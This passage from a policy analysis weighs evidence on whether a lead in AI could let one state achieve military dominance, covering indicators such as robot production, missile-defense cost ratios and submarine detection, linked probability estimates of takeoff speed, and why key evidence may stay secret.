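| Industrial growth | Doubling time of robots and what they make | Under 18 months, with robots doing most of the work | Over 5 years, though AI can do the physical work | About 19 years for US manufacturing output, at mid-2026 growth | Yes |
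| Military adoption | Time from model release to fielded system | Under 6 months for systems that need new units and doctrine | Over 3 years, though AI does most of the staff work | No standard figure; NATO took 15 months from buying Maven | Partly |
| Command networks | Tests on defended networks | AI beats defenders with equally good AI, on the first attempt | Such defenders keep it out for a year or more | AI beat a hardened network with no active defenders in December 2026 | For company networks |
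| Missile defense | Cost of stopping one more missile, relative to the cost of building it | Under 1 to 1, including decoys | Over 5 to 1 after AI has made production much cheaper | No reliable figure; Pimpale's example is 10 to 1 | Partly |
| Hidden weapons | How nuclear states deploy their forces | A state stops relying on its submarines or mobile launchers | States disperse more weapons and keep them dispersed for years | Russia and China keep most in port or garrison in peacetime | Partly |

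**Research speed-up.** The share of research work that AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward automating AI research, but considers it less clear how much faster AI would then improve. Estimates also depend on who makes them. In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought AI was making coding about twice as fast. His rough lower bound was 1.04 times, from a METR study that probably understated the effect because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of four times. The two sides need to agree on a method before they see the next result, because otherwise each could pick the figure it preferred.

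Even if sales of humanoid robots doubled every year, that would be weak evidence, because companies shipped only about 13,000 in 2025 and annual shipments would still take ten years to reach 13 million. Stronger evidence would be factories making robots with hardly any human labor, even in small numbers.

The ratio in the missile defense row comes from Cold War debates. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so an attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000, a hundredfold drop, but he forecasts only a tenfold drop, which would make the costs equal. An attacker that had already destroyed most of its rival's missiles could accept a worse ratio because it would have fewer left to stop.

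Pimpale's own figures suggest that even a tenfold drop would be hard. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for about 21 percent. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks some of that cut is possible because most of what parts cost isn't materials. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost a few thousand. The prices governments pay for satellites and interceptors over the next few years should show whether he is right.

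Changes in how countries deploy hidden weapons, such as submarines, are hard to interpret. If China sent more submarines to sea, its leaders might fear an American breakthrough, which would seem to support the proponents. But having more submarines at sea would also make a surprise attack harder, which supports the skeptics. If a state gave up on submarines after decades of investment, that would be much clearer evidence for the proponents, because the state would probably know something about the submarines' safety that outsiders don't.

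The table has no row for whether leaders would dare to attack or whether victory would bring political control. If a nuclear-armed state surrendered something vital under an AI-backed threat, that would be very strong evidence about both, but the contest might already be over by then.

### Which cruxes matter most

Someone could give every step the same probability as a neighbor and still reach a very different conclusion. Take the first five steps from an AI lead to dominance: AI improves fast, the lead lasts, industry turns it into machines, armed forces adopt them, and the leading state neutralizes nuclear retaliation. If each has a 60 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

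0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. But suppose a fast takeoff, still at 60 percent, would raise each of the other four to 90 percent. Then the chance of all five is

0.6 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 percent.

The second person need not be more optimistic about any single step. If each of the other four steps had a 90 percent chance with a fast takeoff and a 15 percent chance without one, each would still have a 60 percent chance overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15). The two people would give every step the same probability but differ fivefold on the chance that all five happen. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether the steps are linked. Proponents tend to picture a single cause, superhuman AI, that solves the engineering, manufacturing and staff work problems together, while skeptics tend to picture separate obstacles, each with its own experts and history of delay.

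The link also determines how much each new fact should change a person's estimate. If both people learned for certain that takeoff would be fast, the first person's estimate would rise from 8 to 13 percent and the second's from 39 to 66 percent. A skeptic who is unmoved by METR's findings may think that faster AI research does little to improve submarine hunting.

Starting from the linked estimate of 39 percent, these changes have the following effects:

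| What changes | Chance of all five steps |
|---|---|
| A fast takeoff becomes half as likely (30 percent) | 20% |
| Military adoption after a fast takeoff falls from 90 to 60 percent | 26% |
| Neutralizing retaliation after a fast takeoff falls from 90 to 20 percent | 9% |

On these numbers, takeoff speed and nuclear retaliation matter most. Takeoff speed changes the odds of every later step, and evidence about it is already coming in. Nuclear retaliation matters because the link between AGI and military advantage is most doubtful there. Faster research could speed up an army's staff work almost automatically, but it can't reveal submerged submarines unless there is a way of detecting them to discover.

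The link could even be negative. A visible fast takeoff would frighten rivals into dispersing their weapons. If that cut the chance of neutralizing retaliation to 30 percent while the other steps stayed at 90 percent, the combined probability would be 13 percent. Delaney describes a related trade-off in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If takeoff is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead, and if it is too fast, China may not notice in time to respond. He expects an intermediate takeoff lasting months to years, which would probably give China time to act.

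That essay is also a useful model of how to state a view, because a critic can change one of its numbers and see how the conclusion changes. Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay American AI by at least six months. He multiplies the chances of three steps: 70 percent that China will expect superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that China will then resort to sabotage, and 60 percent that the United States will then back down. He describes the three as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require that, because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

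### Feedback strength as well as milestones

Most public attention goes to milestones, such as the first AI to pass a test or the first company to announce AGI. Sytsma advises governments to also watch the strength of feedback, because the same lead can grow or shrink depending on what it feeds into.

Suppose two countries each have technology 1.5 times as good as a rival's. Measured as a logarithm, as in Sytsma, one country's lead shrinks at a rate of 0.2 a year and the other's grows at the same rate. After a year the ratios are about 1.4 and 1.6, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After five years they are about 1.2 and 3. A milestone would look the same in both countries on the first day, so a government can learn more from the direction of change than from the size of the lead.

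Sytsma suggests tracking how fast companies deploy AI, how heavily they invest in hardware, and how much they learn from deployment that improves the next model. Outsiders can estimate the first two from revenue and spending on data centers. The third is harder to estimate because companies don't publish how much customer use improves their models.

The source of the feedback also matters. In Sytsma's simulations, restrictions had much less effect when the feedback came from AI speeding up its own research than when it came from income being spent on more chips. Sytsma recommends preparing a separate plan for each case and working out which one applies. These tests only concern economic leads, though, and a country that passed all of them could still be unable to find a rival's submarines.

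### Evidence that may come too late or stay secret

Governments would like to wait for firmer evidence, but Sytsma argues that each further delay harms the follower more than the last, and that the chance to respond may be gone by the time the evidence is definitive. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough would leave even less warning.

CNAS warns that AGI's arrival might not be a single event or an observable one. It recommends that the US government build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. It also proposes a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier for a foreign government to monitor than an algorithm, so they may give the earliest warning.

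Secrecy hides the evidence on some disputed questions far more than on others. Pimpale reports that the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, and that such radar can detect the wakes of moving submarines in certain conditions. Everyone will be able to see the satellites, but if they proved good at finding submarines, the US Navy would have strong reason to hide it, as it hid its tracking of Soviet submarines.

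A breakthrough in tracking submarines would probably stay secret, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that submarines are safe. If the chance of secrecy is 90 percent, someone who thought it 20 percent likely that a breakthrough had happened should lower that estimate only to about 18 percent after hearing nothing. A lack of reported flaws in nuclear command networks is also poor evidence that they are secure, because an attacker who found a flaw would keep quiet, and so would a defender who had not yet fixed it.

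More openness from AI companies could help settle the disagreement about takeoff speed. In the Asterisk essay, both groups agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that companies should quickly tell the public about their latest capabilities. Every few months, companies could publish how much AI is speeding up their research, measured by an agreed method. No government will publish how well it can find a rival's submarines, so the public will probably learn how fast AI is improving long before it learns whether nuclear deterrence is still secure.
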